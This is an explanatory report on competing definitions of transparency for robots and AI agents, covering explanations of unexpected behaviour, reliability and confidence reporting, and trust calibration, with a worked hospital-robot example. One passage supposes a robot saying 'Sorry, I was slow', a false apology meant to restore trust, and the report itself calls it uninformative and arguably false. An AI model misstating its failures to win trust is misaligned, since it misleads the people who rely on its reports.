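# What "transparency" means for autonomous agents: the competing definitions in robotics and AI

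## What is being defined, and why does the choice of definition matter?

In robotics and artificial intelligence, a machine is transparent if people can find out its state, reasons or limits. Engineers want transparency so that they can repair the machine, users so that they know when to depend on it, and accident investigators so that they can reconstruct what went wrong. Researchers in human-robot interaction, the field concerned with how people and robots work together, have studied transparency since the early 2000s, and standards and laws have since adopted the word, but not with a single meaning. In *System Transparency in Shared Autonomy*, Alonso and de la Puente (2018) call transparency a "suitcase word", AI pioneer Marvin Minsky's term for a word that carries several meanings at once.

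This report is about intelligent agents, which are physical or software systems that sense their surroundings and choose their own actions in pursuit of goals. Unlike a conveyor belt, a robot that plans its own route through a hospital is an intelligent agent, and so is a program that reads a customer's email and books a flight.

### Mental models, reliance and trust

People who work near an agent form a mental model of what it is doing, why, and what it will do next. Fraune and Knepper describe an example in *But Where Are You Going?!*, from a study for Amazon in which 16 warehouse workers walked around a cart-moving robot and thought aloud. When the robot stopped for no apparent reason, one worker took this as a sign of good brakes and added, "I think it could stop for a person." Nobody had told the worker whether the robot could sense people. The guess may have been right, but the stop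 was no evidence for it, and anyone who steps in front of a robot because of such a guess is taking a risk.

Reliance means acting on what an agent says or leaving a task to it. In their much-cited review *Trust in automation*, Lee and See distinguish reliance, which is a behaviour, from trust, which is an attitude. An operator may trust a system but not use it because there is no time to switch it on. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025) had 72 students steer a simulated ship with advice from an automated aid. The correlation between a student's stated trust and how often the student followed the advice was 0.45, so differences in trust accounted for only about a fifth of the differences in behaviour. A study that measures trust alone therefore does not establish what people will do.

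In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley supplied the standard names for two ways reliance can go wrong. Misuse is overreliance. Lee and See cite the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew failed to step in when the automated navigation malfunctioned; the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. Disuse is the neglect of automation that would have helped, as when operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers. Parasuraman and Riley trace much disuse to false alarms.

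Trust calibration is the match between how much a person trusts an agent and how much the agent deserves that trust. Most of the practical case for transparency depends on it. The argument is that better information gives people a better mental model of the agent, which brings their trust closer to what the agent deserves, so they rely on it when they should and not otherwise. Each of these steps is an empirical claim, and any of them can fail.

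Calibration is also hard to judge from behaviour. In Proof News' *Can Robots Help Busy Nurses?*, nurses at a hospital near Seattle describe Moxi, a 300-pound delivery robot that got lost between floors and stalled in front of lifts. They would not give it blood samples, because a late sample is useless. One nurse said they had mostly used it to send candy. If the robot was as erratic as the nurses say, their trust was well calibrated, since candy can arrive late, even though their behaviour looks like disuse. The manufacturer counts more than 1.3 million completed tasks across more than 25 hospital systems, but that total does not show how often the robot arrived on time in this hospital. Without that number, an outsider cannot tell whether the nurses underrated the robot or judged it correctly.

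### Dictionary, conceptual and operational definitions

Glass is called transparent because light passes through it, and an organisation is called transparent if it hides nothing. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) distinguishes two senses of the word for machines, "seeing-through" and "seeing-into". In the seeing-through sense, the user doesn't notice a transparent machine: the operator of a remote arm feels as if there were nothing between hand and object, and the wearer of a transparent exoskeleton, in an example from Alonso and de la Puente, feels no resistance from it. In the seeing-into sense, the machine is more noticeable, because it displays what it is doing, why, and what it will do next. Ordinary usage supports both senses, but they require nearly opposite designs. The dispute over what transparency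 means for autonomous agents concerns the seeing-into sense.

A conceptual definition explains a property in terms of other concepts. Some define transparency as something the robot does, such as explaining its actions. Others define it as a property of the interface, or as the extent to which users understand the robot's abilities and intentions. *What Can You Say to a Robot?* (2025) quotes one that defines it as a result, an appropriate mutual understanding and trust that leads to effective collaboration. Under that definition, no experiment could test whether transparency produces appropriate trust, because a display that failed to produce it would not count as transparent.

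An operational definition says what to observe or measure to decide whether, and how far, something has the property. A recent one comes from Belsare, Karimi and colleagues (2026), in *What Is My Robot Thinking?*. Their users steered a robot arm by joystick while software guessed which object the user wanted and blended its own movements with the user's. The researchers wrote the feedback at any moment as

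z = φ(m, r; ĝ, b)

Here ĝ is the software's best estimate of the user's goal, and b is the confidence it assigns to each candidate goal. The designer controls m, the modality (a picture or a voice), and r, the richness, which determines whether the feedback conveys only ĝ (sparse) or adds confidence figures from b (rich). Anyone can check which of the four combinations of modality and richness an interface uses, and the team varied them without changing the controller.

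In a study with 25 participants and two tasks, feedback brought the robot's guess into line with the user's goal and reduced the number of corrections. Revealing the robot's full set of beliefs did not consistently improve alignment or trust. On a simple shelving task, 52% of participants liked the rich visual display best, while on a more cluttered sorting task, 48% preferred the sparse one. The definition of transparency used in the study let the researchers conclude that showing the robot's guess helps but showing everything behind it may not, whereas a looser definition would have let them conclude only that transparency helps.

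The definition is precise but narrow. Neither m nor r covers why the software chose the bottle rather than the cup, or how often its guesses are right. An interface could therefore get the highest possible score without providing either piece of information.

### What researchers had defined by 2017

The observation that organises the subject comes from three computer scientists at the University of Bath. Theodorou, Wortham and Bryson (2016), in *Why is my robot behaving like that?*, and again in a longer journal version, *Designing and implementing transparency for real time inspection of autonomous robots* (2017), found that "Each study provides its own definition of transparency". Up to then, they wrote, researchers had limited the concept to three things:

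- explanations of abnormal behaviour
- measures of the system's reliability, meaning how often it is right or succeeds under stated conditions
- attempts to define its analytic foundations, meaning the data, methods and principles by which it reaches decisions

They worried that an elderly patient who distrusts a care robot may miss medicine, and that one who does not realise the robot has broken down may go on using it. They proposed defining transparency more broadly, as a mechanism that exposes the robot's decision making.

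The classification is useful but, as its authors acknowledge, based on a small literature. They discuss reliability and unexpected behaviour under separate headings but give analytic foundations no heading, so that category is the least developed of the three. They also use "intelligent agent" only for a robot's hardware and software together, which excludes agents that exist only as software. A year later, Alonso and de la Puente needed more categories, including interface quality, motion that reveals the robot's intent, and the traceability of decisions after an accident.

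The field still has not agreed on one definition. Belsare and colleagues listed several conceptions of transparency in 2026. Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman report that researchers in the neighbouring field of explainable AI have not agreed on how transparency, interpretability, explainability and understandability relate to one another.

The choice of definition matters to a hospital buying a robot or a researcher designing an experiment, because what they should check depends on the definition they use. Theodorou and colleagues note that the definitions do not exclude one another, and a well-built robot could satisfy them all.

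### Forty seconds in a corridor

Suppose a hospital delivery robot carrying medication to a ward stops in a corridor for forty seconds and then drives on. A linen trolley was half blocking the way. The robot waited for it to move, and when it did not, planned a path around it. A nurse on the ward is waiting for the delivery. A visitor standing behind the robot is unsure whether to step past. The robot's engineer hears about the stop the next morning. If the visitor stepped past and fell, an accident investigator would want to know what happened.

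The table shows what the robot would need to convey to these four people under each of the main definitions. The last row is based on wording that Alonso and de la Puente quote from an initiative of the IEEE, a professional body for engineers. Under that wording, transparency makes it possible to discover how and why a system made a particular decision. The entries are interpretations, since none of the definitions was written specifically for a hospital corridor.

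| An agent is transparent if… | Nurse | Bystander | Engineer | Accident investigator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| it explains unexpected behaviour | "Trolley in the way, waiting" | The same message | The same message, with a code | The message, if the robot classed the stop as abnormal |
| it reports its reliability | How often deliveries arrive on time | How often it detects people nearby | Error rates by place and condition | The figures staff had that day |
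| it shows the basis of its analysis | The rule for blocked corridors | Which sensors it uses to find people | Sensor data, planning method, thresholds | The same, as they stood at the time |
| its display lets the operator follow it | Current state, reason, new arrival time | Nothing, unless bystanders count as operators | What the operator sees | What the display showed during the stop |
| a mechanism exposes its decision making | Goal and progress, on request | The same, in plain words | A live trace of each action and its trigger | The trace, if anyone stored it |
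| its movement is legible and predictable | Where it is heading | Which side it will pass on | Nothing beyond the motion | Nothing beyond the motion |
| people can discover how and why it acted | An answer to "why did it stop?" | A general account of what it does | Records to test the design against | A full log of the incident |

A robot whose screen reads "97% of deliveries on time" meets the reliability definition but doesn't help anyone in the corridor understand why it stopped. If the screen were replaced with a complete decision trace that only the engineer's laptop could open, the robot would be transparent to the engineer but not to the nurse or the visitor. *Toward an Interaction-Centered Approach to Robot Trustworthiness* (2025) distinguishes "transparency-in-use", people's comprehension of the robot's actions, from "information transparency", the disclosure of how the system functions.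 If a purchase contract said only "the robot shall be transparent", the vendor could deliver one while the hospital expected the other.

### When experiments share a word

Researchers also use the term loosely in experiments, which affects the evidence. Pharmer and colleagues ran two experiments on their ship-steering aid and called the treatment "transparency" in both. In one, instructions before the task told students which factors the aid weighed, including the rules for avoiding collisions. Students then followed correct advice to turn left 61% of the time, even though turning left goes against those rules. The researchers compare this with 48% in an earlier study and attribute the increase to the explanation. That attribution is doubtful because the algorithm had changed along with the instructions. The paper's introduction also puts the earlier left-turn figure at 63%, which would mean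 there was no improvement unless that figure covers a different set of trials. In the other experiment, half of 56 students saw the aid's confidence in each recommendation as a percentage. They followed its turn advice 75.3% of the time, compared with 72.2% for the other students, a difference well within chance.

*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) treats confidence as distinct from transparency because confidence concerns statistical uncertainty and gives no insight into a system's inner workings. In its experiment, 131 students chose between two uncrewed vehicles for each mission, with advice from an aid that was right 75% of the time. A fuller display of the aid's calculations and projections made students better at accepting good advice but not at rejecting bad advice, and it made them more inclined to agree with the aid in general. Confidence labels had no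 overall effect, but students followed "somewhat confident" advice less often, which helped when the advice was wrong and hurt when it was right.

The two teams found the same thing about confidence, but one counts it as a failure of transparency and the other as a fact about something else. A reviewer who sorted the papers by the labels the papers use would record a disagreement that is mostly about vocabulary.

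The problem extends well beyond these two papers. Of the 17 experiments that van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed, eight based their displays on one published model of transparency, one used another model, and eight drew on various sources. Participants saw or heard anything from coloured borders around icons to a robot announcing why it was turning left. Results for operators' performance and understanding of the situation tended to be positive but varied.

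Even a single team can compare unlike things. In *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, Skraaning and Jamieson (2019) report three experiments with licensed crews in a nuclear power plant simulator. They found benefits in the first two, where the displays exposed automation of individual plant components, but not in the third, where an automated agent carried out whole procedures and had its own dedicated displays. They advise caution about extending the principle to agents. But the third experiment changed both the automation and the display, so we can't tell which change explains the different result.

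## Is an agent transparent if it explains its unexpected behaviour?

In an early study, *Who Should I Blame?*, Kim and Hinds (2006) drew on observations of a hospital delivery robot to ask who gets the credit and who gets the blame when people share a task with an autonomous robot. They counted the robot as transparent if it explained its behaviour. Under this definition, transparency is something the robot does, so anyone standing nearby can check for it.

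Later writers kept the idea but altered the definition. Lyons (2013), in *Being Transparent about Transparency*, describes transparency as the user's understanding of why a machine behaved unexpectedly, which makes it a property of the user instead of the robot. Theodorou and colleagues add a condition by describing a robot that alerts its user only when it classes its own behaviour as abnormal.

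The definitions lead to different conclusions about the same stop. Suppose the delivery robot announces "Trolley in the way, waiting", but the visitor behind it is wearing headphones and doesn't hear. Kim and Hinds would count the robot as transparent because it explained itself. Under Lyons's definition it would not be transparent, because the visitor still doesn't know why it stopped. A robot of the type Theodorou and colleagues describe would make no announcement if its software treated waiting for a trolley as routine.

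### What Kim and Hinds found

The experiment had a 2×2 design in which the robot was either more or less autonomous and either explained its behaviour or did not. According to Kawai, Miyake and colleagues (2023), in *Anthropomorphism-based causal and responsibility attributions to robots*, the robot's autonomous behaviour did not directly contribute to the task.

When the robot was more autonomous, people gave it more credit and blame, and gave less to themselves and the other participants. When it explained its behaviour, people blamed the other participants less but did not blame the robot less. Explanations reduced blame more when the robot was more autonomous.

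The explanation reduced the blame placed on people but did not change the blame placed on the robot. A plausible reading is that someone who sees a robot do something odd, and hears no reason for it, looks for a person who might have caused it. For example, a nurse waiting for medication may suspect the pharmacy of sending it late until the robot reports that a trolley is blocking the corridor. The same message could also lead the nurse to blame whoever left the trolley there. We can't tell from these effects whether the right person was blamed. If a colleague really had given the robot a bad instruction, blaming that colleague less would be a mistake.

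Later work has misreported Kim and Hinds's result. Lyons reports that for more autonomous robots transparency produced "greater blame of the robot and less blame on others", but the greater blame was an effect of autonomy. *Social Impact of Recharging Activity in Long-Term HRI* reports that people blamed the robot less once it explained itself, which Kim and Hinds say did not happen. *The fundamental attribution error in human-robot interaction* reports that people shift blame but not credit to the autonomous robot, whereas Kim and Hinds's abstract reports that they shift both. A designer who read only these summaries could conclude that explanations protect a robot's reputation.

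Arntz, Eimler and colleagues (2021) later examined the same two factors and two outcomes in *On the Influence of Autonomy and Transparency on Blame and Credit*, a short conference paper on flawed collaboration between people and robots.

### Is blame a good yardstick?

Other experiments show that people do blame robots. The University of Washington's *Robots fighting wars could be blamed for mistakes on the battlefield* (2012) describes one in which a humanoid robot, Robovie, miscounted people's results in a scavenger hunt and so denied them a $20 prize. In interviews afterwards, 65% of participants held Robovie at least partly to blame.

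Describing a robot as autonomous also affects how much people blame it. Furlough and colleagues presented 164 people with workplace scenarios, according to the World Economic Forum's *We blame robots for work accidents when they're autonomous* (2019). *Who is responsible?* (2025) reports that participants blamed a non-autonomous robot about as much as environmental factors, and an autonomous one almost as much as the human in the scenario. The autonomous robot still received less blame than the human, which counts against the conclusion Theodorou and colleagues draw from Kim and Hinds's study and the Robovie experiment, that people are more likely to blame a robot than a human coworker. Kim and Hinds's abstract compares more and less autonomous robots, but doesn't report that the robot was blamed more than the people were.

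People also don't always blame a robot more when it seems more autonomous. Kawai and colleagues had 48 people play a repeated game for money against a human, a robot and a computer. All three partners chose at random, and participants always earned less than the 500 yen they had been told was average. Participants blamed the three partners to a similar degree. Those who, after the game, rated the robot as better able to plan and act were less inclined to see it as the cause of their poor result. This may be because people doubt that a capable machine is at fault when the cause is unclear, as the researchers had proposed in advance. The study was small and measured how capable the robot seemed without varying it, so it is only tentative evidence that seeming capable reduces blame.

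Blame, then, depends on how someone has described the robot, how capable it seems and how obvious the cause is. It is a poor measure of transparency because an explanation can shift blame without helping anyone understand what the robot is doing.

### From a mismatch to a message

The same approach applies to software. Theodorou and colleagues group Kim and Hinds's experiment with work by Stumpf and colleagues (2010). They also credit Stumpf and colleagues with the point that even fairly simple programs that adapt to their user's situation can leave that user with "limited and often uninformative" interaction. In a related paper, *Tell Me More?*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues ask what people need to know about an agent in order to fix it. This gives explanations a more practical purpose than settling who was at fault. If a program keeps recommending the wrong songs, a good explanation lets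 the listener correct it.

For an agent to explain its own unexpected behaviour, four things have to happen:

1. The agent predicts what should happen next. The hospital robot expects a clear corridor and a crossing time of, say, twenty seconds.
2. It compares the prediction with what its sensors report. One way to score the mismatch is s = −log p(o | M), where o is the sensor report and p(o | M) is the probability that the robot's model of the world, M, had given to that report. The less likely the report, the higher the score.
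3. It raises an alert if s passes a threshold that the designer has set. With a low threshold the robot interrupts people over nothing, which encourages disuse. With a high one it stays silent through real trouble.
4. It gives a reason. For this it has to work out what caused the mismatch, and the score contains no such information. A robot may calculate that its situation is very unlikely and still be unable to tell a linen trolley from a closed door.

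*Understanding and Resolving Failures in Human-Robot Interaction*, a review of 52 studies, explains that a person must notice a robot's warning, keep attending to it, understand it and be motivated to act. Each stage can fail. Icons on a robot's body can show untrained bystanders whether it is safe to be near, but only if they are looking at it. Permanent signals stop attracting attention over time. The review suggests a short sound to draw attention, followed by detail on a screen, which would probably suit the nurse better than the visitor.

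### Who checks the checker?

The main objection to the second step is that nothing guarantees the robot will recognise its own misbehaviour. In Kim and Hinds's set-up, as Theodorou and colleagues describe it, the robot speaks only when it detects that it is behaving unexpectedly. Theodorou and colleagues call this an attempt to "fix" one black box by replacing it with another. The user could not see into the software that chose the action, and now has to rely on a second, equally hidden piece of software to judge whether the action was normal.

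Theodorou and colleagues also reply, following the roboticist Gat (1992), that recognising that something has gone wrong is often easier than diagnosing it, let alone preventing it. The idea behind "cognizant failure" is that since robots will fail, engineers should at least build them to notice when they have. Most systems that model their surroundings can recognise an unexpected context without knowing why their predictions failed.

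The reply is strongest in the trolley case. The robot predicted a clear path and a short crossing, but its sensors show an obstacle and no progress. It can detect this mismatch without a model of trolleys. Even if the fourth step fails and the robot can only announce "Path blocked, waiting", the nurse learns that the delivery will be late and the visitor learns that the robot has stopped for a reason.

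Suppose that dirt has covered the sensor on the robot's left side, and that the robot's software treats the lack of a signal as empty space. The robot predicts and detects nothing on its left, so the mismatch score stays low while it brushes past the visitor. A monitor that relies on the same sensor as the route planner will miss the same obstacles. An independent sensor might catch this fault, although the engineer would then have to ask what that sensor misses. The review also describes missing data that produces no obvious symptom and a robot that breaks a social norm without detecting that it has done so. People then have to guess what went wrong, and *Helping or watching it happen* notes that users often have to infer the causes of a failure from what they can see the robot do.

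How much does this damage the definition? It depends on what people can conclude from the robot's silence. Suppose that a fraction f of deliveries go wrong, that the robot detects a fraction d of those failures, and that it never raises a false alarm. The chance that a silent robot has failed is then

P(failure | silence) = f(1 − d) / (1 − fd)

In an invented example, one delivery in a hundred goes wrong. If the robot detects 80% of its failures, the chance that a delivery has failed when the robot is silent is about 0.2%, down from 1%. If it detects only 20%, the chance is still about 0.8%, so its silence is hardly informative. Gat's point is enough to justify self-monitoring, but the nurse can't judge how much reassurance to take from a quiet robot without knowing d, the share of its failures that it detects. A robot can satisfy the definition even if nobody has measured d, so someone would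 also have to report that figure.

Even if the robot caught every fault, it could still surprise people by behaving in ways that are normal for it. Lyons imagines a search-and-rescue robot that hovers over one spot for a long time. An operator who knows that it is checking a victim for signs of life will not worry, but one who thinks it is flying home will conclude that something is wrong. The robot is following its plan in both cases, so a monitor that compares its behaviour with that plan would detect no fault. To explain what people find unexpected, the robot would need some model of what they expect. It might also watch their reactions. According to the review, robot failures change where people look, their facial expressions and how they move their heads, and a robot could use those changes as evidence that it has done something odd. This would be of little help to a nurse waiting out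 of sight on the ward.

### Do explanations help?

The most informative experiment here, from *The Journey or the Destination* (Kox, van den Boogaard and colleagues, 2024), tests this last situation, in which the robot follows its own plan and surprises its human partner. Each of 82 participants went on a virtual military mission with a four-legged robot, and the pair had to reach a drop zone in time to meet a helicopter. In training, the robot took the planned route over a bridge. In the mission itself, it turned off early because the river had dried up and it could cross the bed.

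The robot did this in silence for half the participants and gave the other half spoken updates throughout, including "A faster alternative route has been detected, because the river had dried up." The researchers also varied the ending. Some teams arrived two minutes early, while others learned that the riverbed had not fully dried, that quicksand had formed and that the mission had failed.

Participants rated the robot's trustworthiness on a seven-point scale at four moments in the mission. Just after the turn, those who had heard the explanation rated it 1.2 points higher than those who had not. Their trust had held steady, while the other group's had fallen. By the end of the mission, the gap had narrowed to 0.8 points. The updates did not make the task feel more demanding.

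This is good evidence that explaining a surprise preserves trust, but weaker evidence that the trust was deserved. In the failed missions, the robot's explanation turned out to be wrong on the point that mattered, since nobody could cross that riverbed. Yet the researchers found no sign that the benefit of explaining depended on how the mission ended. Participants whose robot explained itself and failed did not differ significantly in their final ratings from those whose robot said nothing and succeeded, although with about 20 people in each group the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. Participants still gave credit for an explanation after learning that it rested on a mistake, which could be defended on the ground that a sensible decision can turn out badly.

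The design also doesn't separate the effect of giving a reason from the effect of announcing a movement. Three of the robot's four messages on the real mission only described its movements, as in "Moving to location: left turn", and one gave a reason. *Should robots display what they hear?* uses "transparency" for what a robot is doing and "explainability" for why. Kox and colleagues compared a robot that did both with one that did neither. The updates made no detectable difference during training, when the robot kept to the plan, so updates alone probably don't account for the result. But a message that said only "right turn" at the crucial moment, without a reason, might have had some of the same effect.

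If trust is the goal, the best explanation may not be the true one. Papagni (2022) found in *Explainable artificial agents* that explanations can help restore trust after it has fallen. *Human–Robot Interaction Strategy of Service Robot with Insufficient Capability in Self-Service Shop* cites research in which, after a failure of competence, a robot regained more trust by taking the blame than by pointing to an outside cause. "Trolley in the way" points to an outside cause, so a hospital that cared only about ratings might do better with "Sorry, I was slow", which tells the nurse nothing useful and is arguably false.

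Some recent work does not limit reports to unexpected behaviour. Zhao, Duggi and Yuan (2026), in *Bridging the Awareness Gap*, built a home system in which one robot, Pepper, stays with the user and reports in real time what another robot, Stretch 3, is doing out of sight as it fetches an object. Pepper gives these reports whether or not anything has gone wrong, so they do not depend on Stretch 3 recognising its own behaviour as abnormal.

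Kox and colleagues' results support the usefulness of explanations but only weakly support this definition of transparency. They define transparency more broadly, requiring that a machine's workings be "inspectable or viewable", but test it with spoken messages. They also scripted those messages in advance, so the robot never had to detect anything. This is typical of the field. In about half of the experiments in the review of 52 studies, a hidden person controlled the robot, and in the other half researchers programmed the errors. Only a few studied unplanned failures. Researchers therefore know a fair amount about how people respond to a robot's scripted explanations, but much less about how often a robot could explain itself without a script.

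## Is an agent transparent if it reports how reliable it is?

Under the reliability definition, a transparent agent tells people how likely it is to be wrong. Explanations alone may not tell them this, since a hospital robot could explain every odd stop and still be late half the time. Lyons describes one version of this definition as communicating "the system's tendency for errors in a given context". That wording is a good basis for an operational definition because an outsider can check what the agent communicated. It also ties the information to a context, which matters a great deal.

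### Knowing why an aid makes mistakes

Lyons takes the wording from *The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003), which reports three studies with students. The students looked at slides of terrain and judged whether a camouflaged soldier was hiding there, with help from an automated aid. At first they considered the aid trustworthy and reliable. After seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted even reliable aids unless they had been told why the aid might err. This explanation increased both trust and reliance, "even when the trust was unwarranted".

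Lyons leaves out that last finding and concludes that the information helped users "appropriately calibrate their trust", which is half right. Knowing why a good aid made errors helped students who would otherwise have stopped trusting it after a few. But calibration also requires trust to stay low when an aid doesn't deserve it, and in that case the explanation raised it.

*Trusted Autonomy and Cognitive Cyber Symbiosis*, a later survey, gives a similarly favourable account of experiments by Dzindolet's group. People received continuous feedback on how an aid's performance compared with their own, and they stopped neglecting it. According to the survey, the group concluded that such feedback teaches people when to rely on automation. But the aid was outperforming them, so anyone who simply relied on it more would have looked well calibrated. To separate learning from a general rise in reliance,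 researchers would also need to test an aid that performs worse than the person.

Lyons also says the students in the 2003 studies received information about reliability, but they were given a reason for errors, not an error rate. Suppose a delivery robot warns that it may fail to detect people in dark clothing. A visitor in a black coat knows to be careful, but not whether the robot misses one such person in ten or one in ten thousand. Knowing the reason may even make the errors seem less important, since a mistake with a known cause is easy to treat as an exception.

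*Supporting detection of hostile intentions* reports a related result for an aid that was right 87% of the time. People who received an explanation rated their trust at 5.49 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.03 for those who did not. But the explanation did not change how often people followed the aid's wrong recommendations, which was 71% of the time across both groups.

These results are evidence against the common claim that people will trust an agent as much as it deserves if it meets the definition. They suggest that an agent should have to report how often it is right as well as give its reasons, though they don't show that the definition is wrong.

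### Telling soldiers the rate

Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009) tested what happens when people learn how reliable a device is. Their experiment simulated a device that helps soldiers avoid shooting their own side. According to *Combat Identification (15au)* (Bryant, 2009), the closing report of the Canadian defence project behind the work, a unit on the rifle sends out a laser query, and a transponder on a friendly soldier's helmet replies. A reply identifies a friend, but if there is no reply, the target may be an enemy, a civilian or a friend without a working transponder.

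In the simulation in *Not all information is equal* (Du, Huang and Yang, 2019), the aid labelled people "unknown" if they did not reply. Half of the participants were told the aid's positive predictive value, the probability that an alert is correct, which here means the chance that an "unknown" is an enemy. The other half had to judge the aid from experience.

The team needed a way to decide whether someone was relying on the aid too much. They used signal detection theory, a mathematical account of how people tell signals from noise. It gives the best threshold for shooting:

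β* = [P(friend) / P(enemy)] × [(V₁ + C₁) / (V₂ + C₂)]

Here V₁ is the value of correctly holding fire, C₁ the cost of shooting a friend, V₂ the value of shooting an enemy and C₂ the cost of letting one go. Shooting is the better choice when the visible evidence is more than β* times as likely to appear when the target is an enemy as when it is a friend. If the two pay-off terms are equal and half of all "unknowns" are enemies, β* is 1. If 80% are enemies, β* falls to 0.25, and the soldier should shoot on much weaker evidence. A soldier who shoots when the evidence is below β* is relying too heavily on the "unknown" label.

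Participants had difficulty estimating the aid's reliability themselves. Those who believed it was more reliable tended to trust it more, and those who trusted it more tended to rely on it more. Telling them the true reliability led to appropriate trust and reliance. This result provides the support for calibration that Lyons looked for in the camouflage studies. Wang and colleagues disclosed the true probability that an "unknown" was an enemy, which is what a soldier has to judge.

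Not every disclosed rate has this effect. In *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias of an Automated Target Recognition System*, people who learned the system's false-alarm rate trusted it more than people who did not, but they trusted it no less when the rate was high than when it was low. That may have been reasonable, because the researchers held overall reliability constant, so the system with fewer false alarms missed more targets. Or perhaps any official-looking number reassures people.

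### An aid that is right 81% of the time

"Reliability" can refer to several different figures. For example, an aid might look for targets in 1,000 scenes, 10% of which contain one. In clear weather it detects 90% of the targets (its hit rate) and raises an alarm in 20% of the empty scenes (its false-alarm rate). In fog its hit rate drops to 60% and false-alarm rate rises to 30%.

| Per 1,000 scenes, 100 with a target | Clear weather | Fog |
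|---|---|---|
| Targets detected | 90 | 60 |
| Targets missed | 10 | 40 |
| False alarms | 180 | 270 |
| Empty scenes correctly passed over | 720 | 630 |
| Right overall | 81% | 69% |
| Alarms that are real | 90 of 270 (33%) | 60 of 330 (18%) |
| Silences that are correct | 720 of 730 (99%) | 630 of 670 (94%) |

In clear weather the aid could truthfully display "81% reliable" or "detects 90% of targets". A user who took either figure as the chance that an alarm is real would be badly wrong, since only one alarm in three is real in clear weather and fewer than one in five in fog. Overall accuracy is an especially poor guide when targets are rare. An aid that never raised an alarm would detect no targets, but it would be right in 90% of these scenes, more often than the working aid.

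The gap arises because there are nine times as many empty scenes as scenes with targets, so even a modest false-alarm rate produces more false alarms than real ones. Bayes' rule gives the general relation, with π for the share of scenes that contain a target, h for the hit rate and f for the false-alarm rate:

P(target | alarm) = πh / [πh + (1 − π)f]

If half of the scenes contained a target, 82% of the same aid's alarms in the same clear weather would be real. The share of alarms that are real therefore depends on where people use the aid as well as on the aid itself. Du and colleagues give a more extreme example of an airport scanner that detects 95% of threats and correctly clears 95% of harmless bags. If one bag in a hundred holds a threat, only 16% of the scanner's alarms are real.

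Du and colleagues compared three kinds of reliability figures that an agent could report, in an experiment with 60 students. Each student used a joystick to keep a drifting circle on target while a detector searched photographs from simulated drones for a person. Students could see only one of the two displays at a time, so checking the photographs meant neglecting the circle. One group learned the detector's overall accuracy. Another learned its predictive values, meaning how often it was right when it raised an alarm and how often it was right when it stayed silent. A third learned its hit rate and correct-rejection rate, meaning how often it raised an alarm when a person was present and how often it stayed silent when no one was.

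All the students worked with a weaker and a stronger detector. When the weaker one was silent, it was right 92% of the time. Students who knew the predictive values accepted its silence without checking in 84% of cases, compared with 47% for those who knew overall accuracy and 38% for those who knew the hit and correct-rejection rates. The last group also had the lowest combined scores. The other two groups had similar combined scores, and the three groups' trust ratings did not differ significantly.

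Du and colleagues aren't quite right to treat 92% as the ideal rate at which to accept the weaker detector's silence. Someone who cannot tell one silence from another runs the same 8% risk every time, so they should either always check or never check, depending on how much effort a check takes. The combined scores are better evidence that hit and correct-rejection rates are the least helpful figures to show. Every group was given some reliability figures, so the experiment ranks the figures without showing that any of them is better than none. The students also had unusual help, because each had to work through an example calculation correctly before starting.

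The comparison may explain why earlier studies of disclosure had different results. Du and colleagues cite one in which learning overall accuracy helped people work with four drones, and another in which learning something close to a hit rate brought no clear benefit. These results may not conflict, because people were given a different measure of reliability in each study.

The best reliability figure depends on the decision. A user needs to know how often alarms are real after hearing one, and how often silence is correct after hearing nothing. A buyer comparing two products needs hit and false-alarm rates, because these can stay the same when targets become rarer or more common. Counts are also easier to use than percentages. Du and colleagues cite research in which people drew more accurate inferences from natural frequencies, such as "30 of the last 90 alarms here were real", than from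 probabilities.

### Averages, conditions and single cases

Even the right kind of figure can mislead if it is fixed, because it averages over everything the agent has done. If a quarter of the scenes in the example are foggy, 29% of all alarms are real, but that figure is too low for a clear day and much too high for a foggy one. Similarly, a hospital robot that displays "97% of deliveries on time" may be almost always on time at night but often late when the lifts are full.

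A context-specific reliability figure covers only cases like the present one. Lyons imagines a rescue robot that warns its team that its sensors detect signs of life less reliably in mountains, so the team can send a different machine or a human search party. The relevant context may also be the type of input. *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation* tests whether explaining a model's bias in advance helps people calibrate their trust. In some blocks of trials, the model was made to perform better on one target letter than on another.

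Context-specific figures are more useful but harder to obtain, because the agent must recognise its context and someone must have tested it there. Narrower contexts also leave fewer trials. A test on 100 foggy scenes would produce about 33 alarms, 6 of them real. The 95% confidence interval for 6 in 33 runs from roughly 9% to 34%, which includes the clear-weather figure of 33%, so the test would not be enough to show that alarms are less trustworthy in fog.

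An agent can also report its confidence in the task at hand. The robot might use its current position, its battery level and the queue at the lift to calculate a 60% chance of reaching the ward by quarter past ten. This may be the most useful information the nurse could get, because it applies to a single delivery. But an outsider can verify fixed and context-specific figures, which are counts of past results. A confidence figure, like self-monitoring, depends on the agent's own software, so the fault that delays the robot may also distort its estimate of the delay.

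### Does stated confidence match the record?

An agent's confidence is well calibrated if, for every level of confidence c that it states,

P(correct | stated confidence = c) = c

When an agent reports that it is 80% reliable, it should be right 80% of the time. The accuracy of these reports is separate from trust calibration, since people can distrust an agent whose figures are accurate or believe one whose figures are inflated.

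To check, researchers can group an agent's statements by confidence level and compare each level with the results. A common summary is the expected calibration error:

ECE = Σₖ (nₖ / N) × |accuracyₖ − confidenceₖ|

Here nₖ is the number of statements in group k and N is the total. Suppose a robot reports 90% confidence before each of 200 deliveries, and 150 of them (75%) arrive on time. It reports 60% confidence before each of another 100, and 60 arrive on time. Its error is (200/300 × 0.15) + (100/300 × 0), or 0.10. This average doesn't show that all of the error comes from the 90% predictions, the ones a nurse is most likely to act on.

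An agent can also have a low calibration error and still report nothing useful. If the target-spotting aid attached "29% likely to be real" to every alarm, in sunshine and in fog, its error over the year could be zero, but its user would learn only the average. To be useful, the figures also have to be higher when the agent is right than when it is wrong. The Brier score, which averages the squared gap between stated confidence and result (1 for right, 0 for wrong), reflects both calibration and this difference.

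Pharmer and colleagues found that confidence percentages made little difference to how often students followed a ship-steering aid. This behaviour alone can't show whether the students wasted useful information or were sensible to ignore the percentages. That depends on whether the aid was right much more often at high confidence than at low. The calibration error could also be added to the definition by Belsare and colleagues, which does not cover how often the robot's guesses are right. This would require recording which object each user wanted.

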